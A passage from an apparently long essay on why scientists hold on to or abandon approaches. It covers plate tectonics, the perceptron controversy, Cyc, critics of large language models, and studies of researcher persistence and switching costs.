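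Some geologists probably converted because their colleagues did. The historian Ursula Marvin described a "bandwagon effect", in which geologists joined the majority and left some of the opponents' difficult cases for later. Le Pichon (2013), in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics in earth sciences*, agrees that scientists set aside observations that seemed to contradict the theory, and says that they adopted it about fifteen years before anyone measured the plates' movements directly. He still considers the change rational, because plate tectonics explained and predicted more than fixism did. Both explanations can be true, since a geologist who knew little about magnetism could reasonably rely on colleagues who knew more. The research also changed as geologists applied the theory to other problems. Stewart, Hagstorm and Small (1981), in *The Breakup and Dispersion of a New Conceptual "Continent"*,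 found that a cluster of plate tectonics articles often cited together in 1970 had dispersed by 1975.

A few people never changed their minds. Arthur Meyerhoff fought plate tectonics until he died in 1994. Maurice Ewing, who led the Lamont observatory, opposed it until his death in 1974. Le Pichon had worked under Ewing and had been a fixist too, but he converted and helped develop the new theory. Ewing thought the ocean could not be as simple as plate tectonics implied. Shortly before he died, he told Le Pichon that each time his ship came back, he hoped for evidence that would prove the theory wrong.

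Ewing is a weaker example of an invested scientist resisting drift than he seems, because his main investment was not in fixism. He had spent his career building instruments, sending out ships and collecting data about the ocean floor, and Le Pichon recalls that he distrusted speculation. His own observatory had produced the Eltanin-19 analysis. Plate tectonics made his life's work more important, so he had little to lose by accepting it except his public position and his belief that the ocean was complicated.

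## Who held on in neural networks and symbolic AI

From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, most AI researchers thought neural networks had failed, and the few who kept working on them looked as stubborn as Meyerhoff and the other geologists who wrongly held out against drift. Neural networks later overtook symbolic AI, in which people write the rules and logical representations by hand, and the same researchers now have a reputation for foresight.

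### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, announced the perceptron in 1958. In a perceptron, sensors on a grid send signals through fixed connections to a layer of intermediate units, which pass signals to an output unit through connections with adjustable weights. The output unit adds up the weighted signals and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, the machine changes the weights slightly. Rosenblatt's group proved that if any set of weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one. In the first public demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly judged whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt told the New York Times that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

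In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what a machine with one layer of adjustable weights can and can't do. The best-known example of something it can't compute is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". Suppose the machine has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*.

| First input | Second input | Right answer | What the weights must satisfy |
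|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *t* is zero or more |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* is greater than *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* is greater than *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* is no greater than *t* |

The second and third rows together require *a* + *b* to be more than twice *t*. As *t* is zero or more, *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*, but the last row requires it to be no more than *t*, so no amount of training can find weights that work. A perceptron can compute ordinary OR with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, although The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* gives OR as the function that defeated the perceptron.

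One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With the other weights at 1 and the output's threshold at 0.5, two active inputs produce a total of zero, so the output stays off. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good procedure for training a network with such hidden units.

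Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, or whether an odd number of points on the grid are active. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit receives a signal from every point. For a perceptron to tell whether a figure is in one piece, some units must receive signals from more and more points as the grid grows. Both results undermine the idea of combining many small, local observations. An ordinary computer can solve either problem with a short program. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception.

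Minsky and Papert said much less about networks with several adjustable layers. They reported an intuitive judgement, without proof, that "the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. The judgement was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, which trains networks with several adjustable layers by working out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly.

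In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) pointed out that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 training examples to learn exclusive-or, and he considered the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated". That was a defensible reading of what networks could do in 1988. But his side had doubted that anyone would find a useful way to train hidden layers, and when somebody did, he objected instead to how slowly the networks learned.

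### Why the field shrank

Two research groups had left neural networks before the 1969 proof that is usually said to have killed research on them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing by the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped working on networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and then built a robot, Shakey, with symbolic methods. Rosenblatt carried on, but his grants dwindled before he died in a boating accident in 1971. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, usually gave projects tens of thousands of dollars, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which backed symbolic AI, could give millions.

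The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that researchers came to read Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed to justify its position. He thinks the book's proofs left considerable room for interpretation, and cites the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s as further evidence. Papert's account partly supports him. Papert admits to "some hostility" behind the work and says he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. He also says that readers took the book to prove far more than it did.

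The rivalry therefore partly explains how a result about one kind of network became an argument against every kind, but researchers also had a real problem that they could not solve. The revival doesn't show that the evidence was equally balanced in 1969. By the late 1980s researchers had back-propagation and much better computers, so a person could reasonably have been pessimistic in 1969 and optimistic in 1988. The proof about single-layer perceptrons was never open to interpretation, but people could reasonably disagree about how much it mattered for networks that nobody yet knew how to train.

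A researcher could leave the field without giving up on the idea. Widrow, for example, moved to other work, where he kept using his learning rule, but Minsky and Papert had not persuaded him. He later recalled that he had found their book's results largely irrelevant, because his group was already studying more complicated networks.

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the late 1990s, when many researchers preferred support vector machines, a method with a stronger mathematical theory. In 2000, the organisers of the field's main conference noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented support vector machines, had bet his colleague Larry Jackel a dinner in 1995 that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of the day, and he lost. Yann LeCun, who signed the bet as a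 witness, had built neural networks that read handwritten digits, and he kept working on neural networks until they became popular again.

### A survey of the people who stayed

In February 1990, when neural networks were popular again, Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere asked researchers in the field why they had started and how long they would continue (*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, 1991). They searched books, journals and conference proceedings from 1988 and 1989, and found addresses for 2,037 researchers in 35 countries. About 1,875 presumably received the twelve-page questionnaire, and 720 (38%) replied. Rappa and Debackere classed as pioneers the quarter of respondents who had entered the field before it was respectable, and compared them with the rest.

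Respondents rated possible reasons for entering the field on a scale of 1 to 7. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks. They gave less weight to leading researchers' opinions, other people's successes, the prospect of recognition, available funding and a lack of other topics. They also cared less about how many others were working on networks and how fast the field was growing.

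The paper's main question was whether students are more adventurous than established scientists. To answer it, Rappa and Debackere looked only at 377 respondents in universities, 95 of whom were pioneers. Nearly 70% of these pioneers were students when they began, compared with 54% of the later entrants. But students and graduates gave very similar reasons for starting. The clearest difference was that students cared less about funding and the cost of entry. Pioneers who started as students even rated the field's intellectual appeal slightly lower than those who started after graduating.

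Rappa and Debackere then asked the academics how long they would continue at the current rate of progress. The 87 pioneers who answered planned to stay for more than ten years. The later entrants, 104 current students and 178 graduates, planned to stay for two to five years. The gap remained when the team compared people of similar age or experience. Pioneers also differed from later entrants on ten of twelve reasons for leaving, such as slow technical progress and unfavourable opinions among leading researchers. The two exceptions were a loss of intellectual interest and a rise in the cost of research.

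The results count against a simple link between career stage and persistence, since the students planned to leave just as early as their seniors. They are harder to interpret as a test of investment, because the pioneers had more invested in neural networks but may also have differed in temperament. A pioneer aged 45 had usually spent many more years on neural networks than a later entrant of the same age. The survey also asked about work and plans, and someone can plan to stay for ten years without being confident that the approach will win.

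A bigger problem is that the researchers could only survey people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, so they missed those who had quit in the 1960s or 1970s. Suppose 400 people entered the field early, and half of them cared little about their colleagues' opinions. If 60% of that independent-minded half stayed, against 15% of the rest, the survey would find 120 independent-minded people and 30 others. Independent-minded people would then make up 80% of the surviving pioneers, compared with 50% of the entrants. Rappa and Debackere conclude that a "pioneering spirit" appears early in a career, but the same pattern would arise if people without that spirit had left during the long winter. They recognise a version of this problem, noting that pioneers who had started after graduating were about ten years older than the others and so more likely to have retired.

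### Symbolic researchers who stayed, and some who moved

The best-known holdout on the symbolic side was Douglas Lenat. In the 1970s and early 1980s he wrote programs that proposed new mathematical concepts and strategies, but the programs repeatedly stopped producing interesting ones. He decided that they lacked common sense, the many everyday facts that people rarely state. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write these facts down in logical form, for example that dead people stay dead. In 1986 he estimated that the project would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

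Lenat led the project until he died in August 2023. By then Cyc had tens of millions of rules and facts, about a hundred times his estimate, and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. It still had not become the general foundation for AI that he wanted, while language models had learned much everyday knowledge by predicting text. In his last paper, published that year, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed 16 things a trustworthy AI system should be able to do and proposed combining language models with Cyc.

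Lenat did respond to evidence. He started Cyc because his earlier programs had disappointed him, and in the following years he gave up on keeping the whole collection of facts consistent, dropped numerical measures of certainty and added more than a thousand specialised reasoning methods. His company also had paying customers, which gave him a reason to continue whatever the rest of the field believed. But when his own estimate proved a hundred times too low, which was strong evidence that something was wrong with the plan, he responded by writing more rules and kept the central idea that people must supply common sense by hand.

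Other researchers did change approach, in both directions. Minsky built a neural learning machine in 1951 and wrote his doctoral thesis on neural networks before he turned to symbolic AI. Rumelhart used grammars and symbolic networks to describe stories and memory in the 1970s, then led the revival of neural networks ten years later. Eugene Charniak, who began with hand-built programs for understanding children's stories, became a leading advocate of statistical methods for language around 1990.

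Drew McDermott lost confidence in one of symbolic AI's ambitious claims but kept working in the field. He had helped develop logics for everyday reasoning, but in 1987 he published a critique of the programme of representing common sense in logic, saying he no longer believed in it. He went on to do symbolic work on planning, so anyone who looked only at the kind of programs he wrote might have missed his change of mind.

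### The critics of language models: forecasts that failed

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since about 2020, developers have built the most capable AI systems around such models. Four well-known researchers have argued that this approach is inadequate. Marcus has argued for about thirty years that neural networks need symbolic components. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can solve kinds of problem it has not seen before. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

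Some of their forecasts have failed. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he thought no text explained something so obvious. Within about a year, people were getting correct answers from language models to questions about situations like this.

In 2023 LeCun also argued mathematically that these models were doomed. If each word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words has a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n* of being correct. When *e* is one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 words has almost none. He thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

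LeCun's formula assumes that nothing catches mistakes. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages. At 400 words a page, the formula would require an error rate below one in 140 million words for even a 50% chance of a correct proof. The project succeeded because it used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so invalid steps could be found and replaced. LeCun's argument may still have some force where nobody can check the answer, but it doesn't set a general limit on what these models can do.

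Marcus's clearest failed prediction is from July 2024, when he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he added that it would not disappear completely. More than two years later, he called one of its products "truly, genuinely amazing". He can still argue, and does, that the companies are not profitable enough to justify their spending, but that is a narrower claim about business.

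His claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, first made in a 2022 essay, is harder to score. In Fortune (2025) he wrote that "pure scaling", meaning more data and computing power alone, might be reaching its limits, and he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in support. If he meant that systems based on neural networks would stop improving, he was wrong. If he meant only that scaling alone would stop working, the later improvements don't show whether he was right, because developers changed their training methods and tools as well as the scale.

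Chollet argued in June 2024 that language models mostly apply patterns they have memorised and that making them bigger would not solve the ARC puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version of ARC, and 88% with much more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and told people to revise their intuitions about AI. He also noted that o3 searched through chains of reasoning before answering, which is closer to what he had recommended than enlarging the model. He predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of ARC, and it scored about 3%.

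AI systems have since progressed faster on newer versions of the benchmark. The first version lasted five years. The second came out in March 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the best team in the prize competition had reached 91%, up from 24% a year earlier. The third came out in March 2026 and places the system in small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% that September.

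That score comes from the organisers' standard setup, in which the model can keep notes as it goes. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness (the software that connects a model to its task). In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats the difference as a reason for doubt. But the model did most of the problem-solving in both setups, and even the lower score would have been hard to reconcile with what Chollet said about language models in 2024.

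### Forecasts that are still open

LeCun made his most precise forecast in January 2025. He said the current kind of language model had three to five years left, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use one as the central part of an AI system. The wording is nearly the same as that of the bet he witnessed in 1995, which was about the networks he was then defending. In December 2026 the forecast still had more than three years to run, but it was doing badly because the strongest systems were still built around language models.

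LeCun's broader claim, that language models are a dead end, has no deadline (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, at a start-up called AMI. In Seoul in October 2026, he accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and attributed this to the predictable sequences in those subjects, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). As evidence of what the models lack, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

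In late November, Yann LeCun said that training on written text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). That could be true but matter little, because developers already train their models on images and on practice at tasks as well as on text. A future system trained this way could match people at everything without disproving the claim.

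Sutton's forecast is open for a similar reason. In a 2019 essay, he argued that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people cite this in favour of large language models, but Sutton disagrees with them. In a September 2025 interview, he said that language models imitate what people write, have no real goals and don't learn from experience as they go along. He expects systems that do learn this way to replace them, and would regard that as another example of his rule, but he gave no date. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train language models, so both he and his opponents could count further progress as support for their views.

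At least one of Marcus's forecasts will be tested soon. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, about whether AI will be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds the bet is worthwhile for Marcus unless he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding, so it is much better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of his.

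He also expects AI to do best where a computer can verify the answer, and worse at open-ended tasks in the real world. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) said that a large set of new mathematical results could be a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can, or a clever use of Lean in a field where proofs are easy to check. After the Riemann proof he leaned towards the second view, and compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which led to little outside chess. He added that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. His forecast that AI will do worse at open-ended tasks is more useful than "will soon flame out", because strong performance on tasks that can't be checked automatically would count against it.

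The critics were not the only ones surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the problem to be solved in 2035. Failing to foresee the proof is therefore weak evidence that investment blinded a particular person, and how that person reacted afterwards is better evidence.

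### When both sides claim to have been right

Marcus said that much of the progress proved him right. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that leading companies had quietly begun to combine neural networks with symbolic methods after years of dismissing the idea. In a May 2026 post on X, he called the trend "absolute vindication". That September, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he welcomed the news that Astra had solved ARC puzzles by writing itself compact symbolic descriptions of each world.

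Whether he is right depends on which claim one tests. He has long said that symbolic tools have to be part of the solution, and he was right about that where some of his critics were wrong, since the leading systems do run programs and use proof checkers. But many people in the symbolic camp, including Lenat, also thought that human designers would have to supply the symbols and rules. Astra is a neural network that learned to write its own, which fits the first claim but counts against the second, so both camps can take encouragement from it.

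Evidence that fits both views should not change anyone's mind much. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the best systems would end up using symbolic tools if Marcus is right, and a 70% chance if his opponents are right, because a capable network might learn to use any tool available. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3 in his favour, so someone who began undecided should end up 56% confident in his view. The failed forecast of July 2024 was a better test, because the two sides expected different things. Marcus talks about the use of symbolic tools much more often than the failed forecast, as most people would.

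The critics also have a lot invested in their positions. LeCun has a company that depends on world models, Chollet co-founded one in 2025 to combine deep learning with automatic programming, and Marcus and Sutton have built careers on their ideas. But LeCun left a senior job to start his company because he already doubted language models, so his belief came before this investment, as with Baumeister. The researchers who defend language models have at least as much money and reputation at stake.

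### Vision or stubbornness

People's opinions of holdouts usually depend on who won. Writers call Hinton and LeCun visionaries for ignoring their colleagues in the 1970s or the 2000s, but call Lenat stubborn for doing the same. The wording can vary even within one field. The Scientist wrote that a few researchers "clung" to neural networks, while Papert, retelling the winners' version, described them as keeping the faith. Olazaran found that researchers rewrote the official history of the perceptron dispute after neural networks revived in the 1980s.

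Success is some evidence of a holdout's good judgement, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. Suppose that 20% of the researchers who hold on to unpopular approaches have real insight, and that their approaches succeed 30% of the time. The other 80% are merely stubborn, and their approaches succeed 10% of the time. Out of 100 holdouts, 6 would succeed through insight and 8 through luck. A holdout who turned out to be right would therefore have a 43% chance of having had real insight, compared with 16% for one who turned out to be wrong.

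LeCun was right about neural networks when most of his field had lost interest in them, and he may think this is a good reason to trust his own judgement over the majority's again. In the example, one such success should raise our confidence in his judgement from 20% to 43%. That is enough to make him worth listening to, but it would not justify ignoring how language models have performed since 2022.

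It is fairer to judge holdouts by what they did before anyone knew the result. Rosenblatt openly discussed the limits of single-layer perceptrons years before Minsky and Papert's book. Lenat published an estimate that others could check, but he did not change his plan when he missed it. When o3 did well on ARC, Chollet said he would be persuaded that AGI had arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. He has since built harder tests and reported when systems passed them, so we can judge whether he is still being reasonable without waiting to learn who was right.

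It also helps to ask whether a holdout is ignoring other researchers' opinions or experimental results. The pioneers in the 1990 survey said they paid little attention to leading researchers' opinions, but a person can do that and still follow experiments closely. Hinton stayed with neural networks for decades but kept replacing his methods, moving from Boltzmann machines to back-propagation and later to training networks one layer at a time. But Lenat revised his methods about as freely while keeping his central idea, so even with this test it would have been hard to tell the two apart in 1990.

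## Is the delay in beliefs, in the cost of switching or in control of a field?

Famous holdouts such as Lenat and LeCun can't show how a typical researcher responds when a new method overtakes an old one. Several teams have studied the publication records of thousands, or even millions, of scientists to find out. They found that most researchers stay fairly close to what they already know, for at least three possible reasons. Researchers may be slow to believe that a new approach is better. They may believe it but think they would lose too much by switching. Or a field's leaders may have so much influence that people with new ideas stay out.

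| Cause of the delay | What researchers believe | What they do | What should speed up change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow beliefs | They trust the old approach more than the evidence warrants | They keep using it because they think it is better | Stronger evidence |
| Switching costs | They accept that the new approach is better | They keep using the old one because retraining would cost too much | Better tools, training or new collaborators |
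| Control of a field | Opinions vary, but people with new ideas expect a hostile reception | Outsiders work on something else | The departure of the people with the most influence |

Publication records alone rarely separate these causes. Suppose three people each published another paper on support vector machines in 2015. The first gave deep learning only a 30% chance of overtaking support vector machines. The second put the chance at 90% but was eight years from retirement and chose not to switch. The third also put it at 90% and had written papers on neural networks, but reviewers had rejected them all. Their publication lists would look the same. A historian would have to ask all three what chance they had given deep learning to identify the sceptic, and see the rejected manuscripts to know that the third had tried to switch.

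### Machine learning researchers after 2012

In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that was far better than earlier programs at recognising images. Many people date the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, from that result. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, machine learning's two main conferences, between 2003 and 2012. It tracked their papers at both conferences until 2022. On average, they had been publishing for more than ten years when deep learning took off, so many had a lot invested in older methods.

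The team measured persistence, or how closely a researcher's papers in a given year resemble their earlier ones. A program called SPECTER2 turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on related subjects. Sets of different sizes, such as one new paper and thirty old ones, tend to look less alike than they are. To correct for this, the team drew a random sample from the larger set to match the size of the smaller one, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The average persistence score was about 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. A researcher who kept working on the same problem but began using deep learning would get a lower score.

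The team measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against other papers at the same conference in the same year, again from 0 to 100. The main analysis compares different years in the same person's career and adjusts for their recent record and their co-authors.

Before 2013, persistence had no clear relationship with impact. From 2013 on, each additional standard deviation of persistence was associated with about 2.7 percentile points less impact. Persistence was also associated with more papers, about 0.28 more a year for every ten extra points. The next table gives more detail for this later period, using a persistence score of 30 to 40 as the baseline.

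| Persistence score | Difference in citation rank (percentile points) | Difference in papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +2.9 | −0.19 |
| 20–30 | +1.4 | −0.09 |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.54 |
| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.8 |
| 80–90 | −8.5 | +3.4 |

When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the result also rose with persistence. A researcher whose university rewarded total output therefore had a good reason not to switch, even if they thought deep learning was the better method. The citation-rank penalty for persistence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, so anyone who checked their own citations in 2015 would have seen little reason to switch. By 2022, the penalty had grown to about 2.8 percentile points for every ten points of persistence.

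People moved least after productive years. Each extra paper in the previous year added three to four points of persistence. Teams that had worked together for longer also moved less. The pattern was similar when comparing people instead of years. Among those still publishing at the two conferences, the more persistent half had published more before 2013 (by 0.45 standard deviations) and had worked in longer-standing teams (by 0.31). Their earlier papers had only slightly more impact (0.12), and they were no older than the rest. People seem to have stayed because they had a productive way of working that they didn't want to interrupt. If they had mainly been protecting their reputations, we would expect their past citations to matter more.

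But some of the link with output may come from how persistence was measured. A researcher with several papers in a year gives SPECTER2 more text to compare, which could raise their persistence score even if their interests had not changed. With a different measure, based on the mix of topics in a researcher's papers, an increase of one standard deviation in persistence was associated with only 0.08 more papers a year.

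The link between persistence and impact is less certain. The team paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 less persistent ones who had been similar before 2013. The persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year, and their impact was about one point lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Bao and colleagues attribute the unclear result to the design, which gives each person a single label for the whole decade and so ignores year-to-year changes. That is plausible, but the result is compatible with anything from a penalty of nearly three points to a small advantage, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main finding.

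Another difficulty is that many researchers dropped out of the sample, which fell from 1,398 people with papers at the two conferences in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left had mostly published less, but before 2013 they had been as persistent as those who stayed. The penalty would be slightly larger if the leavers had continued at their earlier level, and would vanish if their later work had no impact at all. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, because other scientists went on citing the leavers' older papers. Part of the penalty also arises because papers on a shrinking topic get fewer citations whoever writes them. When the team ranked papers only against others on the same topic, the penalty fell by about a fifth.

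The biggest problem for our question is that the score measures whether researchers kept their topics, not whether they kept their beliefs. A high score doesn't show that a researcher doubted deep learning. Some high scorers might even have worked on neural networks all along, and LeCun could score as high as someone who refused to use them. People whose earlier work was already close to deep learning were, if anything, slightly more persistent after 2013, because they had less need to change topics.

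Control of the field probably mattered less here. In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference for deep learning, so researchers who expected a poor reception elsewhere had somewhere to publish. Only 65 of the 5,359 people submitted papers to it that year, but they accounted for about two-thirds of its submissions. Within a few years, the older conferences moved towards the same topics.

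Switching costs fit the results best. Moving reduced researchers' output, and those with the most output to lose moved least. After 2013 researchers also took on more new co-authors, a way to get unfamiliar skills without years of retraining. But slowly changing beliefs could produce much the same pattern, because people have reason to trust a method that has worked well for them. Bao and colleagues cannot separate a deliberate trade-off from barriers to moving, and add that those who moved furthest may have had skills that transferred unusually well. If so, the people who stayed could not have expected the same gain in impact. Changing direction usually lowers impact (the "pivot penalty"), so a researcher relying on past experience in 2013 would have expected moving to lower theirs.

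### What researchers say about switching

Interviews can reveal reasons that publication records leave out. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops programs to handle human language. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each.

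Many interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a breakthrough, researchers rush to apply the new method to every available task. Once they have done the easy work, they study the method's flaws until somebody finds a better method. Interviewees tended to look down on the early papers as obvious, but some had written them anyway, as a safe option alongside riskier projects. Joining the rush is therefore weak evidence that a researcher thinks the method will last.

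The programming languages researchers use can be a misleading guide to their opinions. Several mid-career interviewees strongly disliked Python, and one called it "a horrible language". Yet even its fiercest critics used it for most of their research, because other languages lacked the tools and the community.

Shared software has also made switching methods easier. One interviewee recalled spending about 90% of the time rewriting programs from other people's papers. Since then, free libraries have made the dominant methods easy to use, and some interviewees said new students now need a few weeks to get started instead of six months. In the earlier example of a method that is 30% more productive, cutting the retraining from three years to three months would lower the break-even point from 13 working years to 13 months. Veterans may need longer than students, who have nothing to unlearn, but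 the effort of switching is a much weaker reason not to switch once good tools exist.

The same tools make unusual approaches more work by comparison, because anyone who takes one must build everything themselves. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited one language model, BERT. One interviewee complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons everything else.

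Some interviewees also described control of the field. One said that a paper which breaks with the current paradigm will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". A more common complaint was that the field had grown so quickly that many reviewers were junior and did not know the earlier work. If that is right, the people judging papers were often newcomers trained in the latest method, which is the reverse of what Planck described. A field can evidently push out holdouts too, since another interviewee knew linguists who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

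Funders had influence too. Senior interviewees remembered when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave money with few conditions. One recalled that from about 2001 it wanted better scores on standard tests every year. Some blamed such demands for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011, because neural networks did not do well immediately. Others thought the tests had helped the field by exposing elegant methods that didn't work.

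These accounts support the switching-cost explanation more directly than publication records can, because interviewees gave their own reasons for using popular tools. The evidence on reviewers is weaker. Researchers have a motive to blame reviewers for a rejection, and Gururaja and colleagues had no way to check whether the rejected papers were any good. They interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field, so they heard about those who gave up only second-hand. They also did not ask how confident people were in each method before and after the evidence for it arrived, so we can't tell from the interviews whether anyone's beliefs lagged behind the evidence.

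### When a leading scientist dies

If influential scientists keep others out of a field, outsiders should move in when those scientists die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

To define a star's area of work, the team took each paper the star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life and collected the most similar articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. PubMed matches articles by subject, regardless of who wrote or cited them. The team compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive. The two groups had followed similar trends until the deaths.

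After a star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise outweighed the fall because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. Weighting the two changes by each group's share gives an overall increase of roughly 5% (0.89 × 8.6 − 0.11 × 20.7), close to the team's estimate of 5.2% for all papers. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

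Most of the additional work came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers addressed the subfield's central questions but cited newer research and relied less on the star's papers. Their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

The stars had not used formal powers to keep these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. The increase occurred mainly in the subfields of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a dominant figure.

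A star's influence could also continue after the star was gone. Fewer outsiders tended to enter fields where the star's former collaborators sat on funding panels, wrote journal editorials or held a large share of the grants. Entry also tended to be lower where scientists shared a narrow set of ideas or mostly worked with each other. However, many of these differences were not statistically significant, and the team presents them as correlations.

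This is the best evidence that a leading scientist's presence can affect who works in a field. The cost of switching alone doesn't explain the result, because outsiders still had to learn a new area after the death. Their total output did not rise, so they seem to have given up other work to enter the field. The death changed the reward they could expect for entering.

But newcomers can expect a lower reward without being treated unfairly. Even if every reviewer and funding panel were impartial, a small laboratory might avoid a subject because the leading group would probably publish the same result first. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders stayed away, but could not observe whether the outsiders feared bias or just strong competition.

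The team also did not measure what the stars believed. Planck was talking about opponents who reject a new truth, whereas most of these scientists were doing ordinary work within an accepted framework. The newcomers' papers did not generally contradict or displace earlier research. Most of the effect also came from the subfields of stars who died relatively young, and the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. This makes it hard to take the title as proof that old scientists refuse to change their minds.

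### Why older scientists cite older work

In a study of 12.5 million careers published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans found that older scientists produced less work that displaced earlier ideas. According to Steimer's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (2026), the average age of a scientist's references rises by about one month for each year of their career, which the team calls the nostalgia effect. The University of Pittsburgh's Pittwire reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out about two years before their first publication.

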